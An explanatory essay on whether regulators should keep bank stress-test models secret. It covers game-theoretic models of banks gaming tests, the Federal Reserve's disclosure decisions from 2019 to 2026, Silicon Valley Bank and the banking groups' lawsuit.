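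The bank and the regulator also want different things. In an example from an earlier draft, Leitner and Williams (2020) assume that the safe asset always pays $1. The risky asset pays $2 in normal times and some amount *w*, less than $1, in a crisis. If the bank ends up with less than $1, the rest of society suffers too, perhaps because the bank stops lending. With a 20% chance of a crisis and a social loss of $3.50, for instance, the expected gains from choosing the risky asset are:

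*Bank's gain = 0.8 × $2 + 0.2 × w − $1 = $0.60 + 0.2w*

*Society's gain = bank's gain − 0.2 × $3.50 = 0.2w − $0.10*

The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society gains from it only if it would be worth at least $0.50 in a crisis.

The regulator moves first, announcing a pass mark and whether it will reveal its estimate of the risky asset's value in a crisis. The bank then learns that asset's true crisis value, and the regulator learns its estimate, which it reveals or keeps secret as promised. Next, the bank chooses either the risky asset or a safe one. A bank with the safe asset always passes the test, while one with the risky asset passes only if the estimate reaches the pass mark. A bank that fails must swap the risky asset for the safe one and also suffers a loss, such as a fall in its share price that hurts its managers.

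The bank therefore buys the risky asset if:

*chance of passing × gain from the asset ≥ chance of failing × cost of failing*

If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank knows whether it will pass. It then buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is high enough, even if it knows the asset would do terribly in a crisis. This is the simplest form of gaming, because the bank ignores what it knows about the risk.

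If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to judge its chances of passing from what it knows about the asset. Better assets are more likely to pass, so the bank buys only those above a certain quality. But this threshold may be higher than is best for society, in which case the bank turns down worthwhile investments for fear of failing. As indirect evidence of this danger, Leitner and Williams cite Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino, who found in 2016 that uncertainty about a mortgage rule unrelated to stress tests led banks to cut mortgage lending.

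### When secrecy wins and when it loses

A bank might be able to make a batch of loans that is equally likely to be sound or unsound. The bank knows which, and would gain $10m either way. Society gains $10m if the loans are sound and loses $20m if they are unsound. The regulator's model gives the loans one of four grades:

| Model's grade | Chance if the loans are sound | Chance if the loans are unsound |
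|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 50% | 5% |
| Fair | 30% | 25% |
| Weak | 10% | 20% |
| Poor | 10% | 50% |

The standard test passes loans graded excellent or fair, so sound loans pass 80% of the time and unsound loans 30% of the time. If the regulator reveals the grade, the bank lends whenever the loans will pass. On average, society gains $4m from sound loans (half of 80% of $10m) and loses $3m on unsound ones (half of 30% of $20m), for a net gain of $1m.

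Secrecy does better if failing costs the bank $8m. The bank then makes sound loans, because its expected gain of $8m exceeds the expected cost of $1.6m, but not unsound ones, because the expected gain is $3m and the expected cost is $5.6m. Society keeps the $4m gain from sound loans and avoids the losses from unsound ones.

But secrecy is worse than revealing the grade if failing costs the bank $50m. Even when its loans are sound, the bank's expected cost of failing ($10m) exceeds its expected gain from lending ($8m), so it never lends. Society therefore gains nothing, compared with $1m if the regulator had revealed the grade.

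The regulator can fix this by making the test easier, without revealing anything. If the test also passes loans graded weak, sound loans pass 90% of the time and unsound loans 50%. The bank that would lose $50m by failing now makes sound loans, because its expected gain of $9m exceeds its expected cost of $5m. The bank still avoids unsound loans, and society gains $4.5m. The regulator could also set a harder test that passes only excellent loans. The next table compares society's average gain under the standard test with its average gain when the regulator chooses the best of the three pass marks.

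| Cost to the bank of failing | Standard test, grade revealed | Standard test, grade secret | Best pass mark, grade revealed | Best pass mark, grade secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | $1m | $1m | $2m | $2.5m |
| $8m | $1m | $4m | $2m | $4m |
| $50m | $1m | $0 | $2m | $4.5m |

With the best pass mark, secrecy gives the better result in every row. Leitner and Williams prove that this holds generally in their basic setting, as long as the regulator can set the pass mark freely. An easier test reassures a timid bank, but the bank still doesn't know its result in advance, so it has a reason to use its own knowledge.

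Even when secrecy works, it leads the regulator to reject some sound loans. The bank that would lose $8m by failing makes only sound loans, so every time the regulator fails it, the regulator is making a mistake. The regulator knows this, but if it stopped failing the bank, the bank would start making unsound loans too.

### Telling the bank part of the answer

That cost can be large when a bank has little to lose by failing the test. If failing costs only $4m, the bank makes unsound loans under the secret standard test, because their expected gain of $3m exceeds the expected cost of $2.8m. The harder test prevents these loans but also fails half of sound loans.

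The regulator can do better by keeping the standard test and telling the bank in advance only whether its loans have an excellent grade. If they do, the bank lends regardless of what it knows about them, which is worth $2m to society on average. If they don't, unsound loans have only a 26% chance of passing, so the bank no longer finds them worth the risk but still makes sound loans, which adds $1.5m. The total of $3.5m is more than either full secrecy or full disclosure achieves with any of the three pass marks.

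This is a *cutoff* rule, in which the regulator chooses a level and reveals only whether its estimate is above or below it. The cutoff can also help when a bank is too timid and the regulator can't change the pass mark. With the $50m cost, the regulator could warn the bank when its loans have a poor grade and otherwise say nothing. When the bank gets no warning, sound loans have an 89% chance of passing, so the bank makes them, and society's gain rises from nothing to $4m.

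Leitner and Williams show that a cutoff is the best rule if each message must cover an unbroken range of estimates. Without this restriction, the best rule is *single-peaked*, meaning that the messages make the bank more cautious as the estimate rises to the pass mark and less cautious as it rises further. The regulator may then use the same message for very high and very low estimates. Such a message could tell the bank that its grade is either excellent or poor. The bank would then have an 83% chance of passing if its loans were sound but only a 9% chance if they were unsound, so the message would no longer encourage reckless lending. However, the regulator would have fewer bad grades to include in its other message, which would make that message less discouraging.

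According to the published version, some disclosure may be best if banks have a strong appetite for risk, because a secret test would have to be so strict to restrain them that it would block many good investments. Some disclosure may also be best if a shortage of capital does little harm, because society then loses less when a bank games the part of the test it can see.

### The assumptions behind the case for secrecy

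The case for secrecy depends most on the regulator's freedom to set a pass mark for each bank. If banks differ enough and must all meet the same pass mark, disclosure can be better. Suppose one bank loses $0.5m by failing and another loses $100m. Under any of the three secret tests above, the first makes every loan and the second makes none. With secrecy, the regulator's best option is the harder test, which is worth $2m to society. If it reveals the grades, the same test is worth $2m at each bank, or $4m in total.

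This matters for the Federal Reserve, which in those years compared every bank's lowest projected ratio with the same fixed minimum. The tested banks ranged from regional lenders to Wall Street trading firms, and some probably feared failure much more than others. But Leitner and Williams did not estimate from data how much real banks differ.

Their first draft, Leitner and Williams (2017), put more emphasis on the argument that secrecy can be harmful, which ran contrary to conventional wisdom. It allowed for a cost to society whenever a bank fails the test. If that cost is high enough, the regulator should reveal its estimate, because a bank that can see it will fail never buys the risky asset and so never has to sell it. By 2020 the main result was that secrecy always beats full disclosure if the regulator can adjust the pass mark. The two drafts are compatible, but they show how much the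 answer depends on which costs and constraints the theory includes.

The theory also assumes that the bank already knows exactly how risky its asset is, so the bank learns only about the test from disclosure. But supervisors see data from many banks and may know things that a single bank doesn't. Zhao (2023) argues that the regulator's models can help banks understand how their assets would perform under different conditions, a benefit of disclosure that Leitner and Williams leave out.

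But they also leave out most of the effort a bank must make to assess its own risks. If learning about the asset costs money, a bank that can see the regulator's estimate has no reason to pay for it. This is close to the fear of a model monoculture that Ben Bernanke expressed in 2013. Secrecy doesn't guarantee useful research either. Leitner and Williams point out that a bank may spend its money on predicting the test if that is cheaper than measuring the risk.

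A better model can strengthen the case for either secrecy or disclosure. It helps the regulator restrain a bank through fear of failing, which favours secrecy, but it also makes the regulator less dependent on what the bank knows, which favours disclosure. In one of their numerical examples, Leitner and Williams add noise to a fairly accurate estimate, on a scale from 0 (the original estimate) to 1 (pure noise). Secrecy is better between 0.07 and 0.66, and disclosure is better below and above that range.

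Finally, the theory has only one risky asset and one round of testing, so it can't address what happens when a bank chooses among thousands of loans, or whether publishing a model makes it harder to update, as may have happened at OFHEO.

### Publishing results is a different question

Publishing a bank's stress test result gives information to investors and other banks, though it doesn't tell the bank exactly how to pass the next test. In *Stress tests and information disclosure*, Goldstein and Leitner (2018) study this kind of disclosure and focus mainly on the Hirshleifer effect, in which information destroys opportunities to share risk. If one of two banks will suffer a large loss, and each is equally likely to be the one, they may agree to split it. Once a regulator announces which bank will suffer the loss, the other has no reason to agree.

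Banks may still need some disclosure to share risk at all. If investors fear that any bank might be in terrible condition, they may refuse to deal with any of them. Goldstein and Leitner find that, depending on the circumstances, the regulator should publish everything, nothing, or only whether a bank is above a certain level. The theory of model secrecy also uses a cutoff rule, but to restrain the bank rather than to calm investors.

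The US experience favours publishing results. Before the 2009 test, many analysts and institutions warned that publishing loss estimates for individual banks would be destabilising. The Federal Reserve later concluded that publication had increased confidence. Flannery thinks the greatest benefit of publication may be the pressure it puts on supervisors. If they announce that a bank is weak, they must also present a plan to fix it, so they can't quietly let its losses grow.

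He also disputes Glasserman and Tangirala's conclusion that the results no longer gave investors new information. Flannery and his colleagues measured the size of share price movements in either direction, because investors had anticipated part of the news. Share prices moved unusually far around the results of every test through 2018. That suggests the results still contained news, though some of it may have been about how strict the Federal Reserve would be rather than the banks' loans.

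### From Tarullo's defence to the 2017 proposal

Banks cared more about seeing the models once the tests began to limit their dividends. They complained that even with their best preparations, they could still face an unexpected and costly failure. In 2015 the Federal Reserve began a review and consulted bank executives, investors, academics and public interest groups. Some wanted more detail, especially about how the models changed from year to year. Others warned that too much detail would let banks reverse-engineer the test.

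Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor who led its work on bank regulation, defended keeping the stress-test models secret in a speech in September 2016. "Full disclosure would permit firms to game the system," he said. He expected that banks would then tailor their portfolios to the models' parameters and take risks that the test captured badly. In his farewell speech the following April, he said that if the Federal Reserve published its models, it would have to raise minimum capital requirements materially to counteract the gaming.

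Leitner and Williams think this last claim is only partly right. If a bank hardly minds failing, a secret test must be very strict to influence it. Once the regulator reveals its estimate, strictness no longer makes the bank more careful, so the best pass mark may be lower than under secrecy.

The GAO reviewed the tests in 2016 and recommended more transparency. In June 2017 the Treasury went much further and proposed that the Federal Reserve put its models and scenarios out for public comment. As a compromise, the Federal Reserve proposed in December 2017 to describe the models in more detail and show how they treated sample loans, but not to reveal them in full. Randal Quarles, who had taken over bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, said a month later that he personally believed the disclosures could go further.

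### What the Federal Reserve published in 2019

The Federal Reserve adopted the proposal in February 2019 with few changes. It said in the Federal Register (2019) that more disclosure would make the test more credible, let outside experts suggest improvements, and help banks see how buying or selling a portfolio would affect their capital. It refused to publish the models in full because banks might improve their results without reducing their risks, buy the same assets as each other, or copy the Fed's models instead of building their own.

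The first detailed release came on 28 March 2019 and had three parts:

| What it published | Which models it covered |
|---|---|
| Fuller descriptions, with the form of some important equations and tables of key variables and their sources | All the models that its annual report already described |
| Projected loss rates for groups of loans with similar risk characteristics, with summary statistics for each group | Corporate loans and credit cards |
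| Portfolios of hypothetical loans, with a projected loss rate for each portfolio | Corporate loans and credit cards |

Those two types of loan had accounted for about half of all projected loan losses in the 2018 test (Federal Reserve, 2019). The document had more than 30 tables (American Banker, *Fed offers more details on stress test models*). The Federal Reserve also released data files of the hypothetical loans (RegReport, *Fed releases more info on its stress-test models*, 2019), which resembled loans that banks had reported. The credit card loans were grouped into a high-risk, a low-risk and a typical portfolio. The Federal Reserve planned to add two more types of loan in 2020 and eventually cover assets such as securities.

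The Federal Reserve withheld the complete equations and their coefficients. In a description reproduced by Flannery, it explains that each part of a bank's revenue or expenses, such as the interest it earns on a type of loan, depends on its level in earlier quarters, the bank's characteristics and "one or more of the macroeconomic variables" in the scenario. This gives a bank the general form of the calculation, but without the coefficients it can't work out what a two-point rise in unemployment would do to its revenue.

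The files on hypothetical loans also omitted some information. The Federal Reserve intended to include enough variables for outsiders to estimate losses themselves, but not necessarily every variable its models used. The loss rates came from the previous year's scenario, so a bank still had to guess how the new scenario would change them.

A bank could nevertheless learn a lot without seeing the equations. It could run its own model on the high-risk credit card portfolio and compare its projected losses with the Federal Reserve's. If the bank projected losses of 25% and the Federal Reserve 20%, the bank would have reason to think that the test was too lenient on that kind of borrower. Banks could already make this comparison each summer for their whole credit card business. The new data let them make it for particular kinds of borrower, which is more useful to a bank looking for loans whose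 risk the test understates.

The timing of the disclosure gave some protection against gaming. The Federal Reserve published the details in the first quarter, after it had fixed the balance sheets for that year's test on 31 December. A bank could use the information only to prepare for a later test, by which time the models might have changed. For the 2019 test, the Federal Reserve revised both the credit card and the corporate loan models, along with those for car loans, commercial property loans and debt securities.

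Unlike a cutoff rule, the Federal Reserve's 2019 disclosure showed how its models treated both high-risk and low-risk loans, but only for two types of loan and without the full equations. Leitner and Williams's result on the benefits of partial disclosure therefore doesn't directly support it. They even suggest that it might do some harm, because banks may treat the hypothetical portfolios as benchmarks and buy similar loans, knowing how the test will treat them. Banks would then neglect other loans that they understand better but whose test results are harder to predict. No study has shown that banks did this after 2019.

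### Slower changes to the models and the scenario

The Federal Reserve also made the test more predictable with a policy statement published at the same time in the Federal Register (2019). It promised to phase in the largest model changes over two years, defined as those that would have moved any bank's CET1 ratio by at least 0.5 percentage points in earlier tests. In the first year, the Federal Reserve averages the projections from the old and new models. For example, if the new model would lower a bank's ratio by 0.8 percentage points more than the old one, the first year's projection is only 0.4 points lower than the old model's.

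One commenter objected that phasing in the largest model changes would delay the use of important new data. Another wanted the Federal Reserve to phase in all material changes. The Federal Reserve rejected both requests, but it let changes that only re-estimate a model's coefficients with new data take effect immediately. That exemption avoids the main failure at OFHEO, which never re-estimated its default model. The phase-in still applies to large design changes, so a serious design flaw can affect half the projection for another year after the Federal Reserve discovers it.

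In the statement, the Federal Reserve also committed not to tell banks anything about the test that it didn't tell the public. A commenter had asked for confidential discussions when a bank's own projections differed from the official ones, similar to those between the ECB and European banks. The Federal Reserve declined because it wanted every bank, including those new to the test, to have the same information. But it would continue to tell banks about faulty data and let them correct it.

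In 2017 the Federal Reserve proposed amending its scenario policy so that the test could cover a new risk, a rise in the cost of short-term funding, which is money that banks borrow for days or weeks and must keep renewing. Gelzinis (2018) of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, welcomed this addition in *The Fed's Proposed Stress Testing Changes Are a Mixed Bag*. He noted that the investment bank Lehman Brothers had financed as much as $200bn of its balance sheet with overnight loans before it failed in 2008. But the Federal Reserve left the addition out of the final version and said it would study the idea further, according to RegReport's *Fed policy changes for 2019 aimed at more transparency in stress testing* (2019).

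### Too much disclosure or too little

The Federal Reserve received twelve comment letters on the disclosure proposal, from banks, trade groups, academics and public interest groups. Most supported the proposal in general but disagreed about how far it should go. Some wanted the Federal Reserve to publish the full models for public comment, which they thought would make the models more accurate. Others wanted it to release all the important formulas and the results of its own checks on how well the models worked. Opponents of full disclosure said that the test had to stay flexible and that banks should not be able to predict it perfectly. One of them cited OFHEO's published test as a warning.

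The Clearing House, the large banks' association, asked for every equation in every model. It argued that banks would lend and invest more if they could plan their capital with more certainty. Flannery takes this to mean that they would hold less capital, because they would no longer need extra in case the official loss estimates were higher than expected. Whether society gains depends partly on whether smaller banks would have made the same loans anyway.

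Gelzinis thought the benefits of the 2017 proposal probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he wanted the Federal Reserve to show that the new loss rates would not help banks tailor their balance sheets. He was more worried about the Treasury's plan, since banks could use the comment process to lobby for milder scenarios. Gonshorowski (2019), by contrast, argued in *Transparency Still An Important Concern with Dodd–Frank* that too little about the tests was public. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, he urged the Federal Reserve to follow the GAO's recommendations and then reveal as much about the models as possible. Otherwise, he argued, the public could not judge whether the tests were necessary or even useful.

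Flannery gave the most detailed case against further disclosure, in a paper for a Federal Reserve conference in July 2019. He doubted that secrecy was much of a burden on banks. The requirement depends on a bank's total projected losses, so surprises on different types of loan should partly cancel out. No bank had failed the numerical part of the annual review from 2015 to 2018, so either banks were holding a lot of extra capital to be safe, or they could already predict the results fairly well. He cites Gallardo and colleagues, who found that results became more predictable from 2011 to 2016 and that banks managed their capital more tightly, which supports the second explanation. Large banks have often held more capital than they need anyway. In the late 1990s, long before the stress tests existed, the capital ratios of the 100 largest were on average 75% above their required minimums.

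He weighed these modest benefits against two drawbacks. Banks would make more of the loans whose risks they thought the Federal Reserve underestimated, so the test would become worse at finding risky banks. They would also rely more on the Federal Reserve's loss estimates in their own decisions. A bank with two independent estimates of the same loss should combine them and give more weight to the more precise one. The more precisely banks know the official estimate, the more weight they all give it, and the more similar their loans become.

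The evidence for the first cost is weaker than Flannery's conclusion suggests. He relies heavily on OFHEO, whose published model went badly out of date, but there is little evidence that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac exploited its errors. His argument that disclosure would bring little benefit is stronger, since banks' ability to predict their results suggests that secrecy wasn't causing many nasty surprises. But the absence of failures is not a measure of how many worthwhile loans banks gave up to stay safe, which is the cost of secrecy that Leitner and Williams emphasise.

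Because banks could already predict much of the recession scenario, Flannery saw little reason to hide it as long as the model's parameters stayed secret. But he wanted the shocks to trading positions kept confidential until after the as-of date, since a bank could quickly reduce the positions they would affect.

Flannery also worried that the hypothetical portfolios were the "beginning of a slippery slope", because disclosure had no obvious stopping point. The Federal Reserve later published its models in full, after a lawsuit. Instead of the portfolios, Flannery suggested publishing each bank's projected revenue and losses in the baseline scenario, in which the economy develops normally. A 2018 law had abolished the milder adverse scenario, which banks had compared with the severely adverse one to see how the models responded to a worse recession. With baseline figures, banks could make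 a similar comparison and roughly estimate the models' sensitivity without learning the exact coefficients.

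## 2020–2024: capital set by one scenario, and the risks it left out

In October 2020, a year after publishing part of its models, the Federal Reserve began using a formula to set each bank's stress capital buffer from its result in the severely adverse scenario. A single hypothetical recession, usually with falling interest rates, now helped determine how much capital the largest American banks had to hold, which gave them a stronger reason to study the models.

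### The value of a tenth of a point

Before 2020, supervisors could restrict a bank's payouts if it missed the fixed minimum or planned its capital poorly. Barr (2025), a Federal Reserve governor, recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that banks called the planning assessment subjective and the whole review unpredictable. Under the new system, supervisors still examined a bank's planning but could no longer reject its payouts for poor planning. Barr thinks this left the Fed less room to consider what was unusual about a particular bank.

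The formula made small improvements in test results more valuable, especially to strong banks. The invented bank's ratio fell to 9%, so it would have passed the old test comfortably whether the fall was 3.0 points or 2.9. Under the formula, the smaller fall cuts its requirement from 8% to 7.9%, which frees $100m if the bank keeps a fixed cushion above its requirement. The change mattered less to banks that had been close to the old minimum, since a tenth of a point already let them pay out more. It also mattered less to banks at the 2.5% floor, where 16 of the 34 banks stood when the Federal Reserve (2020) announced the first buffers.

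Some banks had tried to improve their results even under the old system. In the late 2010s, according to Barr, they bought "macro hedges", many of which would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the scenario. The hedges reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They were cheap because they were short-term and investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely. But as a real recession developed, the banks would have had to keep renewing them at prohibitive prices.

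Barr's account of gaming by American banks is the most specific one, although he names none of the banks and was arguing against disclosing the models. It also weakens his argument somewhat, because the banks gamed the tests while the models were secret, apparently needing only a predictable scenario. Supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges case by case, which a formula alone could not have done.

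Banks can also improve their results openly, by appealing. Five banks did so in 2020, and the Federal Reserve rejected all five appeals. American Banker (2024) reported that the Federal Reserve lowered Goldman Sachs's requirement in 2024 after the bank argued that certain one-off costs of selling businesses should not count. An appeal like this may make the result more accurate, but banks have no reason to appeal against errors in their favour, so successful appeals will tend to lower requirements.

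### Volatile buffers and predictable results

Banks that complained of volatile buffers and Glasserman and Tangirala, who had earlier found the test's results highly predictable, can both be right. Suppose the projected falls in three banks' capital ratios are 3, 4 and 5 points one year, and a harsher scenario raises each by a fifth the next year, to 3.6, 4.8 and 6 points. The two years' results are perfectly correlated, but the third bank needs another $1bn of capital for every $100bn of risk-weighted assets.

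The actual buffers of six large banks show a less tidy version of this pattern:

| Stress capital buffer, % | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| Morgan Stanley | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Citigroup | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Wells Fargo | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
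| Bank of America | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

Between 2023 and 2024, the average of these buffers rose by about half a percentage point, but the correlation between the two years' buffers was 0.96. In 2025 the Federal Reserve cut the average by 1.3 percentage points. Goldman Sachs dropped from first place to third, but the correlation with the 2024 buffers was 0.82. Six banks are too few for a general conclusion, and the 2.5% floor hides any movement below it.

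An individual bank's buffer can change substantially from year to year. The Federal Reserve raised Bank of America's buffer from 2.5% in 2021 to 3.4% in 2022, then lowered it to 2.5% in 2023. Some banks also change places in the ranking. The Federal Reserve set the buffer of DB USA, Deutsche Bank's American business, at 7.8% in 2020, 4.5% in 2021, 9.3% in 2023 and 13.9% in 2024.

Some of this volatility reflects real changes in risk. The banks' combined CET1 ratio fell more in the 2024 test than in the 2023 test, and MNI's *Fed Says All Largest 31 US Banks Pass Stress Tests* (2024) gives the Federal Reserve's reasons: banks had larger credit card balances and riskier corporate loans, more borrowers were behind on their payments, and the models projected less revenue.

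Volatile buffers do little to prevent gaming as long as the ranking of loan types by projected loss stays the same. If a harsher scenario raises the projected losses on A and B by a fifth, to 9.6% and 4.8%, moving $20bn from A to B saves the invented bank $0.96bn instead of $0.8bn.

The Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for large banks, used the uncertainty of stress test results to argue for more disclosure. It cited research by Paul Kupiec, who applied six mainstream models to 14 banks. Depending on the model, the number of banks short of capital ranged from zero to six, and their total shortfall ranged from zero to more than $900bn. This range shows how much a result can depend on the choice of model, but not how much the official results change from year to year. The Forum conceded that Kupiec's models were much simpler than the Federal Reserve's.

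Feldberg and Metrick (2021), in *Stress Tests and Policy*, suspect that banks' complaints about models are often really about having to adjust their capital quickly. Even if everyone agreed on a perfect model, banks would want to adjust more slowly than regulators would like, because cutting dividends or issuing shares alarms investors, and much of the benefit of adjusting quickly goes to the rest of society. If they are right, regulators can address the complaint without publishing any equations, for example by averaging two years' results, as the Federal Reserve decided to do in 2026.

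### The failure of a bank that had not taken the test

In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers for failing to handle basic interest rate and liquidity risk, and its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough.

The Federal Reserve had not yet stress-tested the bank, so the test did not give it a misleading pass. According to the Fed, the bank came under its large-bank supervision only in February 2021, when the bank's assets passed $100bn. A 2018 law and the rules that followed had loosened the requirements for banks of its size. The Fed concluded that without those changes the bank would have faced supervisory stress tests "at an earlier date". The law firm DLA Piper (2023) says in its summary of the Fed's review that the requirements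 would have taken effect in 2020.

An earlier test might not have revealed the problem. CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023) reported that the Federal Reserve had gone nearly a decade without testing a scenario resembling the 2023 economy. Except in 2013 and 2015, almost all its scenarios had combined a recession with falling inflation and sharply lower short-term interest rates.

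Such a scenario can make a bank with too many long-term bonds look safer. Suppose the invented bank, with its $12bn of capital, owned $50bn of bonds whose price changed by about 6% for every one-point change in interest rates. The bonds would gain about $6bn if rates fell by two points, but they would lose about $9bn, three-quarters of the bank's capital, if rates rose by three points.

Even a scenario with rising rates might not have reduced Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio much. DLA Piper notes that looser rules let the bank calculate its capital without counting unrealised gains and losses on bonds it might sell. The invented bank could also lose $9bn on its bonds and still report a ratio of 12%, until withdrawals forced it to sell them. A capital test also doesn't model a run by depositors. In 2019 the Federal Reserve decided against adding even a rise in short-term funding costs to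 its scenarios.

Supervisors already knew about some of the bank's weaknesses. At the end of 2022, they had 31 unresolved findings against it. One from November 2021 concerned the design of the bank's own liquidity stress tests, and one from November 2022 concerned its modelling of interest rate risk. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, a meeting with the Board on 14 February 2023 covered the effects of rising rates, with specific reference to the bank. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

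The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* reports the argument that ordinary supervision was more likely than the special rules for large banks to catch these problems. The unresolved findings partly support this view, since supervisors found weaknesses without a stress test but did not get the bank to fix them in time.

### Exploratory scenarios

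In October 2023, Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the 2024 test would include exploratory scenarios and additional market shocks. These would inform supervisors but would not affect any bank's buffer, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Barr* (2023). The Federal Reserve could therefore use variables outside its published scenario policy and look for new or neglected risks. It had already tried one extra market shock, based on a milder recession with more inflation.

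The 2024 exercise applied two kinds of funding stress to all the tested banks, MNI reported, and included two shocks to trading books. Barr later said that the Federal Reserve had explored stagflation, in which high inflation accompanies a weak economy, and the failure of large nonbank counterparties.

These results did not affect capital requirements, so banks had little reason to rearrange their balance sheets for them. But this also meant that a bad result would make a bank safer only if supervisors acted on it, and they had been slow to act at Silicon Valley Bank.

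### What a second scenario reveals

Parlatore and Philippon (2023), in *Designing Stress Scenarios*, treat each scenario as a question about risks that a regulator cannot see directly. In their model, a bank's answer has a simple form:

*Reported loss = sum of (the bank's exposure to each risk × the size of that risk in the scenario) + error*

Suppose the only two risks are unemployment and interest rates, and ignore the errors for now. One scenario gives the regulator one equation with two unknowns, so very different banks can have the same result:

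| | Bank X | Bank Y |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for each one-point rise in unemployment | $1bn | $2bn |
| Loss for each one-point rise in interest rates | $1bn | $3.5bn |
| Unemployment up 5 points, rates down 2 | $3bn | $3bn |
| Unemployment up 2 points, rates up 3 | $5bn | $14.5bn |

In the first scenario, Bank Y's gains from falling rates hide its larger losses from unemployment. The second scenario reveals the difference, and the regulator can then calculate both exposures exactly.

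In reality, every estimate contains errors, and these grow faster than the scenario's severity because banks have little data on extreme events. Banks also tend to make similar mistakes because they rely on the same history. A regulator might believe that a bank loses $1bn for each point of unemployment, give or take $0.2bn. In a scenario with a five-point rise, that uncertainty amounts to $1bn. How much the regulator learns depends on the size of the errors:

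*Share of uncertainty removed = uncertainty² / (uncertainty² + error²)*

If the typical error is also $1bn, the test removes half of the uncertainty, measured as variance. A ten-point rise doubles the uncertainty to $2bn, but if the typical error grows to $4bn, the test removes only a fifth. A more extreme scenario can therefore be less informative. In *Designing Market Shock Scenarios*, Abdymomunov, Duan and colleagues (2024) accept that a single scenario can miss vulnerabilities, but try to capture as much risk as possible with relatively few scenarios.

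Repeating the same kind of recession also has diminishing value. If a regulator already expects a bank to be heavily exposed to unemployment, another unemployment scenario is unlikely to change what the regulator does. Parlatore and Philippon find that the regulator should put more weight on risks that many banks may share, because it can then learn about other banks from one bank's results.

They also used American data on loan losses to estimate what this information is worth. For setting capital requirements, it improved little on a simple rule based on an average adverse scenario. It was much more useful for targeted measures, such as limits on particular kinds of loan. Well-designed scenarios combined with such measures were worth about as much to society as a 10% cut in the cost of bank capital.

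This supports the Federal Reserve's decision to keep one familiar scenario for capital and use others to look for hidden risks. But the estimate covers only credit losses at a representative bank. It leaves out the interest rate risk that caused Silicon Valley Bank to fail, and any benefit from spotting one unusual bank among many. The model also treats banks' exposures as fixed, so it does not account for banks rearranging their holdings to suit the scenario.

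If banks do rearrange their holdings, using a second scenario to set capital would also make it harder for them to lower their requirements that way. If the worse of two results determined the requirement, Bank Y could no longer offset its unemployment losses by buying long-term bonds, because those bonds would increase its losses in the scenario with rising rates. But the requirement could never be lower than under the first scenario alone, so requirements would rise unless the regulator reduced them elsewhere. The second market shock that the Federal Reserve adopted in 2026 applies a similar idea to trading books.

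### Separating the test from capital

In 2025, by contrast, Barr proposed that supervisors stop using stress tests to set buffers. Most banks outside the systemically important group would keep a fixed buffer of 2.5%. Systemically important banks with a lot of trading would face an additional requirement linked to their trading risks, so that total capital did not fall. Supervisors could then change scenarios and models freely, and could still require extra capital from an individual bank in exceptional cases.

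Feldberg and Metrick also wanted supervisors to experiment with "nightmarish hypotheticals" and to be wary of forcing individual banks to change their capital quickly. They still supported the stress capital buffer, which the Federal Reserve had proposed but not yet adopted when they presented their paper in 2019. They thought it combined the strengths of fixed minimums with those of requirements that change with test results.

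Barr accepts that his plan would make requirements less sensitive to each bank's risks. The invented bank would have the same buffer whether it held mostly A or mostly B. It could not lower its buffer by moving into loans whose risks the models understate, but it also could not lower it by giving up loans that really are dangerous. Banks could also shift to gaming the fixed rules, as they did with 364-day credit lines.

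## 2024–2026: the lawsuit and the publication of the full models

Banking groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, after it twice declined to publish its stress test models in full. The Fed published them within a year, although no court had ordered it to. The final rules of 30 September 2026 make public comment on scenarios and models a permanent part of the test. Michael Barr, the governor who opposed these rules, expects banks to use the models to hold less capital against the same risks. Supporters expect a fairer and more accurate test. Neither side has much direct evidence, because no large American bank has yet taken a test in which the models were public and the result affected its capital requirement.

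### A lawsuit over secret rules

The American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio business groups filed the suit in a federal court in Ohio on 24 December 2024. They brought it under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make rules. *ABA, trades sue Federal Reserve over stress testing framework* (2025), in the American Bankers Association's magazine, *ABA Banking Journal*, sets out their case.

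Before an agency adopts a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them. The groups argued that the scenarios and models were part of such a rule because they determine how much capital a bank must hold. They said the Federal Reserve therefore had to seek comment on each year's scenario, every model and any later change to either. They also argued that an agency cannot create legal obligations in secret, and that the Federal Reserve's reasons for secrecy were arbitrary. They did not object to stress tests or capital requirements themselves.

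The Federal Reserve replied that the stress capital buffer was a supervisory tool to which the act did not apply, according to Banking Dive. The Bank Policy Institute complained that the Federal Reserve had described each bank's buffer in a brief as the outcome of a case-by-case "adjudication". That label matters because an agency can decide an individual case without asking the public to comment. The stress test applies the same equations to every bank, as a rule would, but each bank gets its own number and can appeal against it, as in an adjudication. The court never decided which description was right.

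The groups also responded to the argument that banks would game published models, saying that the Federal Reserve could deal with gaming through its ordinary supervision and that conforming to a legal standard was a good thing. Conforming is good when a bank gives up dangerous loans, but not when it moves into loans whose risk the models understate. The point about supervision is stronger, because by Barr's own account supervisors dealt case by case with the hedges that banks bought in the late 2010s to improve their results. But handling cases individually requires discretion, which the industry wanted to limit. SIFMA's *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios Improve Transparency, But Leave Key Questions* (2025) reports that several of the same groups sent a comment letter welcoming the draft scenarios for 2026 but objecting that they left open questions about the Federal Reserve's discretion.

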